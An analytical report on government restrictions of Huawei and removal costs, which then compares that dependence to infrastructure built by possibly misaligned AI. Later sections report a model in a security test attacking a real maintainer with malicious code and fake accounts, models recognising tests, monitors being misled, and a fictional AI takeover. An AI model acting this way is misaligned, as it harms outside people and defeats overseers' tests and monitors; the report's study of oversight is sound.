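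Australia has softened its position slightly. In 2018 the government found no set of controls that would "sufficiently mitigate" the risks. The 2025 guidance makes the weaker claim that no set would "completely mitigate" them, which is true of almost any risk. The guidance also accepts that some exposure to extrajudicial direction "may be unavoidable", because supply chains are global and only a few companies make certain components. It recommends that operators that hire outside companies to manage a network should be able to cut off those companies' access at any time and should log everything the companies do. Britain relied on controls of this kind, but Australia treats them as an addition to choosing a safer supplier.

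### Governments that went on buying

Many governments in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America never restricted Huawei, and some European ones were willing to use it. Hungary's foreign minister announced in November 2019 that the company would help build the country's 5G network.

A 2022 decree allowed Spain's government to classify suppliers as high-risk, but by mid-2025 the government had not used it to exclude Huawei. In July 2025 Spanish media reported that the interior ministry had awarded contracts worth about €12m for Huawei systems that store recordings from court-ordered wiretaps. The government said there was no security risk. The chairs of the US House and Senate intelligence committees asked their government to review what intelligence it shared with Spain.

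Unlike a phone network, a storage system that is cut off from the internet gives its maker few opportunities to steal data or shut the system down remotely, so the Spanish government's answer may have been correct. But the stored recordings are extremely sensitive, and Britain had kept high-risk vendors away from all wiretap equipment. At the end of August 2025 Spain cancelled a separate contract worth about €10m, under which Telefónica would have used Huawei equipment to upgrade a network for universities and research centres that also served the defence ministry. The government cited its digital strategy and strategic autonomy. Spain continued to buy from Huawei but weighed the risk case by case, without publishing a clear test.

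### From a European toolbox to a European law

The European Union left these decisions to its members for years, because national security is their responsibility. In October 2019 it published a joint risk assessment that warned about suppliers from a "hostile" country, or from one without "legislative or democratic checks and balances". ChinaFile's *The Future of Huawei in Europe* (2019) noted that the assessment did not explicitly name China. The EU toolbox, a set of recommended measures rather than an outright ban, followed on 29 January 2020, a day after Britain decided to admit Huawei to parts of its networks. The toolbox advised governments to assess each supplier's risk profile, including the chance of interference by a foreign state, to keep high-risk suppliers out of the most important parts of their networks, to use several suppliers, and to raise technical standards.

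The toolbox was not binding, and by June 2023 only ten of the 27 EU members had restricted or excluded high-risk suppliers. That month the European Commission said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers, and that governments were justified in excluding them.

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act to make exclusion compulsory. Under the proposal, the Commission could designate countries that posed a cyber security risk and then classify suppliers with ties to those countries as high-risk. Once a list of these suppliers was published, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of the network. The Commission, or any three member states, could also request a joint assessment of a particular supply chain, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains.

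The draft named no country or company, but China objected at once. Its foreign ministry said that the plan lacked a factual basis, politicised cyber security and violated market principles, according to MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026). Agence Europe's *Revision of Cybersecurity Act already drawing criticism from China and Huawei* quotes a Chinese response saying that the country's companies "have never endangered Europe's national security". Huawei has long made the same argument from a clean record, but it does not address a rule about what a foreign state could make a supplier do.

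European operators resisted for more practical reasons. In September 2026 the heads of 17 of them warned that the rules could cost the industry up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). They also feared that removal would interrupt services and use up money meant for 5G and 6G, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper sympathetic to their case. Operators had reason to stress the cost of removal because they would pay for it, but they also know best how long the work takes. Some governments were sympathetic. Member states proposed making the 36-month limit more flexible, depending on the level of risk, the condition of the network and the available alternatives, according to a document seen by Reuters and reported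 in Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

In late November 2026, Politico reported that the member states had also dropped the power to designate risky countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Kitson (2026) writes in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that regulators would instead focus on individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the change, but Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that the EU could lose influence by failing to name its adversaries.

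The change may make less difference to Huawei than the reaction suggests. The EU still intends to consider the risks from foreign states when it assesses each sector, and anyone deciding whether Huawei is a high-risk supplier will soon have to consider what China can make it do. But designating a country would have covered all its suppliers at once. Judging them one at a time will probably take longer and give each company more opportunity to contest the decision, and operators' time limit would start only when the list of suppliers was published. The member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on the final law.

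## What does it cost to remove a builder once its work is in place?

Huawei and ZTE supply about 32% of Europe's telecoms equipment, according to Science and Technology Daily, so the proposed European law would mostly affect networks that already exist. Replacing a supplier costs an operator more than the price of new equipment, and the total depends heavily on how much time the operator has to do it.

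### How an operator becomes dependent

Because early 5G ran on top of 4G, operators needed the same supplier for both. BT launched 5G in the big cities, where Huawei had supplied most of its 4G stations, so most of its early 5G equipment came from Huawei too. Vodafone used a single supplier at each site for 2G, 3G and 4G. To remove Huawei from 5G, both companies therefore had to replace older equipment as well. Howard Watson of BT and Scott Petty of Vodafone explained this to the Defence Committee's inquiry, *The Security of 5G*, in July 2020.

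Adding 5G to an existing base station takes it out of service for a day or two. Replacing all of its equipment takes it out for two to three weeks, and engineers may have to close a street and lift equipment onto a roof by crane. Vodafone had 18,000 base stations and needed to replace Huawei's equipment at about a third of them. If it spread the work evenly over seven years, 33 to 49 stations would be out of service at any time. Over three years, it would be 77 to 115.

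Even the higher number is less than 1% of Vodafone's stations, so it does not explain why Watson warned of "blackouts across the country" if Parliament moved the deadline to 2023. But BT relied on Huawei about twice as much as Vodafone did, and mostly in cities, where neighbouring stations would probably have gone out of service together. When an MP suggested that the operators were raising a false alarm, Watson answered that they had given the government figures for the number of sites and the time each would take.

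Staff also have to learn a new system. Vodafone hoped to use Open RAN, which lets an operator build a base station with antennas, computers and software from several companies. Petty said his engineers first had to learn to run these products and make sure they were secure, and he did not expect to use them widely in cities until 2024 or 2025. Watson thought BT would have to wait until 2026 or 2027. By then, BT would have replaced much of its Huawei equipment with conventional products, which had to last seven years to pay for themselves. Leaving Huawei quickly made BT more dependent on Nokia and Ericsson.

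A dominant supplier can also leave its rivals with too few orders to compete. Three high-risk vendors hold 70% of the world market for equipment that connects homes to fibre. Without them, Nokia would probably be the only large supplier left, according to GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026), a study by the research arm of the mobile operators' association.

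BT had prepared for the possibility that China would suddenly order Huawei to leave Britain. It had arranged for a third party to hold a copy of Huawei's software in escrow and release it in agreed circumstances. BT planned to run the equipment itself while it installed replacements. This would have protected BT against the loss of Huawei's support, but not against something hidden in the software.

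### Britain's progress towards 2027

When the British government announced its Huawei ban in July 2020, it estimated that the ban would cost up to £2bn and delay 5G by up to three years, according to GSMA Intelligence's *Huawei's ban in the UK* (2020). Watson expected BT to take 12 to 18 months longer to extend 5G across the country.

BT had put its cost at £500m in January, when it only had to reduce Huawei's share to 35% by 2023. Even that reduction meant 4,000 extra site visits. In July, Watson said BT could remove Huawei from 5G completely by 2027 for the same £500m. A mobile network normally lasts seven or eight years, so BT would have replaced much of the older equipment by then anyway. Vodafone could save less this way because it had just modernised its 4G network.

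Before the July decision, Vodafone told MPs that removal would take at least five years and cost "single figure billions" of pounds, according to ITPro's *Vodafone, BT*. That figure is hard to reconcile with BT's estimate, since Vodafone used much less Huawei equipment. Petty later declined to give a figure in public. He said Vodafone was discussing its costs with the government, which could help by reducing what operators paid for radio frequencies and regulation. A company seeking such help has a reason to estimate high.

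In 2022, the UK government postponed two interim deadlines, giving operators 11 more months to remove Huawei equipment from their core networks and three more months to meet the 35% cap on it in full-fibre networks. Ministers said in *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) that the pandemic and supply shortages had delayed a small number of operators, but they expected most of the others to keep to the original dates.

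BT missed even the later deadline for the core and risked a fine of up to 10% of its revenue or £100,000 a day, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024). It missed the deadline despite having moved most of its 5G traffic. Watson had earlier said that about 90% of BT's 5G data already ran through an Ericsson core, according to City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*.

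BT did better with its masts, removing Huawei completely from its 5G radio network and largely from 4G by March 2026, more than a year and a half before the final deadline. "We've now removed that vendor from our 5G network and built it again," its technology chief, Greg McCall, said in The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026).

Much less is public about the other operators. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, said in *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it had no list of breaches by the four largest operators. It collects information on their progress and reports it to the technology secretary, who decides whether they have complied. Ofcom added that national security might prevent it from releasing such information in future. With about a year left, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the whole industry will meet the deadline.

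Replacing Huawei's equipment may have affected customers. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reported that replacement had taken longer than expected and that Ben Poskaitis of NetCov, a connectivity company, partly blamed it for London's 5G falling behind that of other British cities. His explanation is plausible given how much Huawei equipment BT had in big cities, but other differences between the cities could also explain the gap.

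### America's funding shortfall

The United States chose to reimburse operators, most of them small, for replacing and disposing of equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress provided $1.9bn in 2020, about 38% of the $4.98bn in costs that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved. In January 2023 the FCC told Congress that the shortfall could stop some operators from starting or finishing the work.

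Congress did not authorise the missing $3.08bn until December 2024. The FCC borrowed it from the Treasury in March 2025 and gave most operators until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June 2026, operators had certified that 53 of 126 projects were complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). That was up from 13 in the FCC's previous report, in December 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) noted. Lack of money had evidently caused much of the delay.

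Other problems contributed too. About 35% of the operators that sent recent updates had trouble obtaining new equipment, up from 17% six months earlier, and some blamed competition for the same products. About 15% reported a shortage of workers, about 15% bad weather, and 11% problems with permits or site access. The FCC gave extensions to most of the operators that had not finished. Level 3, which received enough to cover only about 30% of its estimated costs, has until May 2027 to finish.

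The FCC has repaid the loan with money from a June 2026 auction of radio frequencies that raised $3.572bn, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). The removal work continues, and in August the FCC told operators to keep reporting every 90 days until they had finished (*Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients*, 2026). The final cost is uncertain because the FCC had approved only $1.49bn in claims by the end of May.

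### Who paid for Europe's estimates?

The €40 billion that European operators cite is the top of the range in the 2026 GSMA Intelligence study, which put the cost of removing Chinese equipment at €30–40 billion. Seven operator groups paid for the study: Deutsche Telekom, Fastweb, MEO, Orange, Telefónica, United Group and Vodafone. European Commission staff give a lower estimate in the *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026). They expect mobile operators to pay €3.4–4.3 billion a year for three years, or about €10–13 billion in all.

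Huang (2026) pointed out in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* that much of the gap comes from what each study counted. The Commission's estimate covered only mobile networks. The industry study estimated €16–22 billion for those, plus €9–12 billion for the transport networks that carry traffic between sites and about €5 billion for fixed broadband. For mobile networks alone, the industry's figure is about 1.6 to 1.7 times the Commission's, rather than three times.

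The seven groups estimated their own costs, and GSMA Intelligence extended the results to the rest of the EU. For the upper figure, it assumed that every other operator would pay as much per connection as the seven. This is probably too high, because 71% of the operators surveyed had launched a network with equipment from high-risk vendors in the previous ten years, compared with 51% of the others. For the lower figure, it assumed no cost for operators with no record of such equipment in their recent networks, but the records were incomplete, so some of these operators may have had it.

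The study also appears to count the full price of new equipment, although BT's experience suggests operators would have replaced some of the old equipment soon anyway. But it leaves out disruption to customers and the remaining value of the equipment operators would scrap. Drei, an Austrian operator with several thousand mobile sites, expects to pay several hundred million euros, according to People's Daily Online's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026).

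These estimates all come from parties with a stake in the result. The operators want to avoid the bill, and the Commission was defending its own proposal. The European Parliament's research service thought the Commission had made a strong case for reform but found gaps in its analysis, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*. Huawei is also a major source of income for the operators' association, partly through the association's trade fair. Iain Morris, an editor at the trade publication Light Reading, thought this made the association a poor source but did not prove its study wrong, according to Digi.no's *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa* (2026). Huawei said it had no part in the study. KPMG, working with the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, gave an even higher estimate of €57.4 billion, but this includes wider losses as well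 as replacement costs.

Removing a supplier can also raise the price of the equipment operators buy afterwards. GSMA Intelligence estimated this effect using a standard index of market concentration, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 5,000 for two equal suppliers. Without the high-risk vendors, it would rise from 2,901 to 4,816 for mobile equipment, and GSMA Intelligence estimates that prices would rise by 24%. Together with smaller increases for other equipment, this would add about €8.5 billion to operators' costs between 2027 and 2030. GSMA Intelligence acknowledges that its method is a rough test of suppliers' incentives to raise prices and does not predict actual prices.

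### Why waiting for proof can be expensive

A simple example shows how a buyer might decide when to remove a supplier. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the supplier will betray the country, and that this would cost £50bn. The expected loss is then

0.02 × £50bn = £1bn a year

If the supplier would otherwise stay for another ten years, removing it avoids an expected loss of about £10bn. This ignores interest and treats each year's risk as separate. Suppose removal costs £2bn in the first year, and the cost rises by £2bn each year as operators install more equipment. Removal is then worthwhile in the first four years, breaks even in the fifth, and costs more than it saves from the sixth.

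Now suppose the government waits, and in the eighth year it receives intelligence that raises the yearly chance of betrayal to 3%. The expected loss over the next ten years is £15bn, but removal costs £16bn, so the government has less reason to act than it had at the start, despite having better evidence. Conclusive proof might raise the yearly chance to 10% and the expected loss to £50bn, which would easily justify spending £16bn. But if the government and the operators could raise no more than £12bn, they could not have paid for removal after the sixth year, whatever the evidence. A patient hostile supplier might also provide no proof until the betrayal.

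The damage the supplier could do by betraying the country would probably grow too as the country came to depend on it more. If that damage grew as fast as the cost of removal, removal would stay worthwhile, but the country might still be unable to afford it.

A government can also stop new purchases while it waits. If it does this in the second year, removing the equipment in the eighth year still costs only £4bn, and the new intelligence justifies it. The cost may fall as the equipment wears out, because the operators would soon have to replace it anyway.

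### What if the threat was never real?

The 2% chance in this example could combine a one-in-five chance that the supplier is hostile with a one-in-ten chance each year that a hostile supplier betrays the country. If the government removes the supplier in the third year, it spends £6bn. Four times out of five, the money replaces a supplier that would never have done any harm. The decision was still reasonable on the evidence, just as it is reasonable to insure a house that never burns down.

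Removal would be a mistake if the government had badly overestimated the risk. If the yearly chance of betrayal is 0.2%, the expected loss over ten years is only £1bn, and removal would cost more than it saved even in the first year. A tenfold error is easy to make, because wars between major powers are rare and nobody has a long record of suppliers being used in them. Officials could justify any expense by imagining a large enough disaster, so they also need to explain why they think the disaster is likely.

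Those who remove a supplier that was not hostile might never discover their error. A removed supplier does no harm whether or not it was hostile, so the policy appears to have worked. Customers then pay more for equipment from fewer suppliers, and operators have less money and fewer engineers for other defences. The NCSC took the risk to other defences seriously when it advised against quickly removing Huawei from all British networks.

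If the supplier turns out to be harmless, a freeze on new purchases will have cost less than removing its equipment. Operators may pay more for new equipment, but they can keep using what they have. In a seven-year removal like BT's, much of the extra cost comes from replacing equipment before it wears out. A government that is unsure of the threat can therefore save money by setting a deadline close to the end of the equipment's normal life, but the country remains exposed to the supplier in the meantime.

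## How far does an AI that builds infrastructure resemble Huawei?

British operators came to depend on Huawei before anyone had a good way to judge what it would do in a crisis, and people could come to depend in the same way on an AI that builds infrastructure. Such an AI might be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and it might be helpful only until it no longer needed to be.

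### The argument

The reasons for distrusting Huawei can be restated with an AI in the company's place:

1. An AI builder offers infrastructure that is better or cheaper than the alternatives, so people accept it.
2. While people can still easily stop it, a patient misaligned AI has as much reason to behave well as a trustworthy one. Its good conduct therefore reveals little about what it will do later.
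3. Inspectors can find flaws in what the AI has built, but flaws are poor evidence of its loyalties, and inspectors cannot rule out every hidden function.
4. The AI keeps its access to the infrastructure, because it maintains and updates it and may also run it.
5. As people rely on more of this infrastructure, the AI could gain more by turning against them, and they would find it harder to replace.
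6. People may therefore become unable to manage without the AI before they have good evidence that they can trust it.

The conclusion doesn't imply that the AI is probably hostile, and estimating how likely that is requires other evidence. Usefulness, continued access and dependence would cause concern with any builder. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents may work in critical national infrastructure, and the potential harm grows with their access. The claims about conduct and inspection are more open to dispute, because testing an AI is very different from testing a company.

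The claim about conduct also assumes a particular kind of AI. To bide its time, an AI must have a long-term goal, understand that people would stop it if they knew about that goal, and keep the goal while its developer updates it. An AI whose only goal is to finish its current task has no reason to bide its time.

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, described a related problem that can arise without such a plan. He named it after Shakespeare's King Lear, who gave his kingdom to two daughters, who then treated him differently once he had no power over them. An AI might sincerely behave well while people control it, but behave differently when they do not. Tests for lying would not reveal this, because the AI would not be lying.

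### A robot economy

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives a fictional example. In one of its two endings, an American company finds signs that its best AI is misaligned but keeps using it because a Chinese rival is close behind. That AI designs a more capable successor to serve its own goals. In 2028 the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones where AI systems can build factories and robots with little regulation. The company converts car plants to make robots, and forecasters expect output to reach a million a month by mid-year. People grow richer and the AI seems helpful. In 2030, when the robots can keep the economy going without humans, the AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons.

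Dependence grows much faster in the scenario than it did with Huawei. British operators had more than seven years to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks, while people in the scenario have only about two years between the first robot factories and the attack. Even if they changed their minds halfway through, they would have little time to build replacements, and they would probably need the robots to build them.

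The AI in the story also stops needing customers. Huawei's argument that betraying its customers would be commercial suicide had some force in peacetime because the company depended on sales. An AI that controlled power stations, mines and robot factories could support itself, so losing people's trust would not harm it.

However, the scenario is a poor example of good conduct that reveals nothing, because the company gets a warning and carries on for fear of losing a race. In the other ending, the company heeds the warning and returns to AI systems whose reasoning people can read, and the AI never takes over. Both endings are fictional, so they are not evidence of how likely these events are.

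### Chinese AI models are a different comparison

People who compare AI with Huawei usually have cheap Chinese AI models in mind, as Krejsa, Costello and Benich did. Here the Chinese state is the possible enemy, and the model takes the place of the router. China's intelligence law applies to AI companies as it does to Huawei, so Australia's test of whether a foreign government could direct the supplier needs little change.

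How far the comparison holds depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's computers and customers use it over the internet, the arrangement resembles Huawei's managed services. The developer can see what customers send and can change or withdraw the model at any time. But many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. If a customer downloads these and runs the model on a computer with no outside connection, the developer cannot read the customer's data or switch the model off. The developer could still have trained the model to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code, in certain circumstances, and this could be as hard to find as a hidden function in a router.

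A customer who bought an American model instead of a Chinese one would avoid most of the risk from the Chinese state, but the American model could still be misaligned. Banning suppliers by country of origin, as governments did with Huawei, does not address misalignment.

An AI from the buyer's own country answers to no foreign state, so the main reason Australia and Sweden excluded Huawei doesn't apply to it. But officials knew roughly what China wanted, and could guess that it would be most tempted to shut down a network during a war. They could also threaten to retaliate. If an AI had picked up its goals by accident during training, people might not know what those goals were or when it would act on them.

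### Replaying an attack

An AI model is a computer file, so testers can copy it, put it back in an earlier situation, change one fact and see whether it behaves differently. Investigators could never do this with Huawei. After the intrusion that Australian officials described in 2012, they had fragments of code and secret informants, but no way to rerun the events with different technicians.

In July 2026 UK AISI was testing how well AI models could hack. It asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of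 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute discovered the incident after its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July.

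During the attack, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They returned the model to the point just before it submitted the malicious code. They then edited the summary of earlier work that served as its memory, adding up to 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation.

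With all 16 statements in place, the model went on with the attack in all 25 runs, even though it usually said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm a real person. A lack of information about the maintainer therefore cannot explain the attack. In another 25 runs, the researchers also explicitly told the model not to attack, and it still attacked in three.

The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, and every one supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers called this "motivated reasoning" and thought the likely motive was to finish the assigned task.

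A patient hostile supplier would have been very unlikely to risk exposure over a security exercise. The model behaved more like the Huawei programmers who gave unsafe functions the names of safe ones, apparently to get their work past the rules. The incident is strong evidence that an AI can do serious unauthorised things while trying to be useful, but it does little to show whether any AI is waiting for a better opportunity.

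### Records and readings from inside

Developers can also keep far better records of an AI's work than operators kept of Huawei's. The Dutch operator KPN, for example, had no log of whether Huawei's technicians had listened to calls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A set of transcripts it had missed contained a fourth, from seven months earlier. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

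Nobody could have searched fifteen years of Huawei's maintenance work this way. But Anthropic was searching its own records, and the first scan shows how easily a search can leave out important files.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal states while it works, using interpretability tools to look for meaning in them. When the NSA broke into Huawei, it could read Ren Zhengfei's email but not an intention that nobody had written down. Interpretability tools might eventually reveal such an intention in an AI, but the results so far are indirect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an Anthropic procedure in which an investigator uses these tools to examine a transcript, and a second model scores how strongly the readings connect a state, such as awareness of being tested, to something the model did.

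The developer has most of these advantages, and the buyer may have none of them. Even AISI, which could read the models' full written reasoning, lacked the information about training needed to explain Mythos 5's behaviour with confidence. An electricity company that bought control software written by an AI would probably know much less. But if the model's weights are public, the company can run its own tests. In this respect, a Chinese model that anyone can download may be easier to check than an American one that only its developer can inspect.

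### Staged temptations

Testers can easily stage temptations for an AI, whereas no government could stage a war to see what Huawei would do. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also studied the models' written reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

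| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
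| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. A buyer who saw only their scores could not have told the two models apart. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal why it acts, but Huawei's customers had no comparable evidence about the company's reasons.

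The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret. In 89% of runs it correctly said that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real network. The attacks were still outside the task it was authorized to do.

Other staged tests have gone better. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. This result is more informative than Huawei's clean record because the researchers chose the temptations and watched closely, but it covers only temptations they could think of and make convincing. According to UK AISI, finding out whether a model will misbehave is "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do.

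### Did newer Claude models really improve?

If testers find that an AI behaves badly, its developer can retrain it. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, attempted the attack in 60% of runs. By the autumn, its successor, Mythos 5.1, was attempting it in 0.3%. Huawei's promised software overhaul, by contrast, had brought little visible change by its second year. If better training explains the drop in attempted attacks, developers can correct an AI's conduct much faster than Huawei's customers could correct the company's.

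The other explanation is that the newer models have become better at noticing tests. During the exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would behave as intended, in only 2% of runs. The later Claude models raised it far more often. They usually gave harm or the limits of the task as their reason for stopping. This could be a sign of real improvement, but a model trying to pass the test would give the same reasons. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. AISI's researchers said they could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

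The replays of the July incident are another reason for caution. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code in the 100 new exercises, but they often continued Mythos 5's attack when the researchers placed them in the middle of it. The replays used a looser measure that also counted preparations for an attack, but the models' behavior still depended heavily on how the situation began. Only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, and the researchers thought this might be partly because it was more suspicious of being tested.

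An AI that builds infrastructure would often take over work that another system or an earlier version of itself had started. Even without hidden goals, it could be dangerous if it refuses to start harmful work but will continue harmful work already under way.

### When a model suspects a test

The suspicion of being tested has become very common. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology news article about AISI's December findings, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in a pre-release test. The model may have considered the possibility without being sure of it or changing what it did. Anthropic's own audits tried to measure that effect and, as cheema reported, found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic said little about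 whether this made the choices better or worse.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a hostile AI misbehaves in one in ten of the staged temptations that it takes to be real, and never in one that it recognises as a test. If it recognises none of them, its chance of passing 100 tests is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 38,000, so a perfect score is excellent evidence that the AI is not hostile. If it recognises 96% of them, it misbehaves in only 0.4% of tests, and its chance of passing all 100 is

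0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 67%

A tester who initially put the chance that the AI was hostile at 30% would still put it at about 22% after it passed. Because tests of an AI are easy to repeat, the tester could run 1,000 and cut a hostile AI's chance of passing them all to about 2%. But this assumes that each test has an independent chance of fooling the AI. If the AI recognises something all the tests have in common, running more of them will not help.

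The AI's suspicion could also work in people's favour. An AI that could not tell tests from real work would have to behave well in both to avoid being caught. This protection depends on the AI being no less suspicious in real use than in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. That figure comes from a different model and a different measure, so it is not directly comparable with the 96%, but it suggests that the gap between tests and real use could be large.

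An AI's suspicion that its situation isn't real can also make it more dangerous. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated. An AI running part of a power grid might take risks it would otherwise avoid if it decided the grid was an exercise.

Better simulations would help test how an AI responds to small temptations, such as a chance to cheat on a task. It would be much harder to convince a capable AI that it had gained control of a country's factories and power stations, because it could check. The most important test for a robot economy may therefore be impossible to run.

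### Would a second model be safer?

When Britain removed Huawei, operators could turn to Nokia and Ericsson. Both companies' products had flaws, but nobody suspected either of answering to Beijing. Models from rival AI developers may be more likely to share a fault. Six of the eight models in AISI's exercises, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, tried to deliver malicious code at least once. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents in which models from Meta and Google went after real targets. They suspect that rewarding models in training for finishing tasks may also favour convenient false conclusions, though they describe their evidence as indirect. If they are right, a buyer cannot avoid the fault by switching between developers that train their models this way.

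In the earlier example, voting among three suppliers cut the risk of sabotage from 10% to 2.8% only because their risks were independent. If a shared fault would turn all three hostile together, the risk would stay at 10%. Real AI models probably fall between these two cases. Their attack rates ranged from 0% to 60%, so their faults are not identical, and a second model is still worth having.

Many copies of one model give almost no extra protection. Some of Huawei's former employees gave evidence against the company, but copies of an AI that ran a country's phones, water and electricity might all respond to the same opportunity in the same way, leaving none to refuse or warn somebody.

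### AI that checks AI

Although Huawei paid the inspectors in Banbury, they were human. An AI can produce far more code than people can read, so other AI systems will do much of the checking. Developers already typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 to run their simulated exercises and to classify what each model did, so Opus 5 graded itself as well as seven other models. A checker with the same fault as the builder may miss the behaviour it is meant to find. Thompson's tampered compiler was dangerous for a similar reason, since people used it to build the next compiler. Nothing suggests that Opus 5 graded dishonestly, and the researchers examined some of the results themselves.

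An honest checker can also be misled. In an earlier incident, Mythos 5 explained its actions in a way that made them look legitimate, and Anthropic's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

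Mathematical proof avoids part of this problem, because a proof checker can verify a proof without anyone having to trust the AI that wrote it. Even a misaligned AI could usefully prove that its software cannot send data outside the network, subject to the usual limits of such proofs.

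## What would the rules applied to Huawei demand of AI-built infrastructure?

Suppose a national electricity company replaces its control-room software with a system that an AI builder designed and wrote. The system forecasts demand, chooses which power stations should run, and sends commands that open and close switches on high-voltage lines. Supply has to match demand every second. If they differ too much, power stations disconnect automatically to avoid damage, and a whole region can lose its electricity. The AI maintains the system after delivery and produces an update most weeks, and the system has worked well so far.

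Britain's rules for Huawei suggest how the company buying the system might protect itself, but one of them could rule out the purchase. The NCSC told operators not to use high-risk vendors in "any safety-related systems in wider critical national infrastructure", which would include a grid's control software. Some of the NCSC's criteria for a high-risk vendor concern a foreign state, but the others, such as market share, openness about engineering and past behaviour, apply to an AI almost as easily as to a company. The NCSC also warned operators not to assume that every high-risk vendor was Chinese.

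A government could therefore reasonably ban AI-designed software from grid control for now. But the ban would become hard to maintain once AI had written much of the ordinary software that control systems depend on, which is a reason to consider what the narrower rules would require.

### Checking the software that runs

For years the inspectors in Banbury could not confirm that the code they read was the code in British networks. The grid company can avoid this problem by compiling the AI's source code on its own computers with standard tools and installing only the result. It would still need Wheeler's check against a tampered compiler. It should also insist on one version for all its control rooms, because Huawei's five versions of one base station made the inspectors repeat much of their work.

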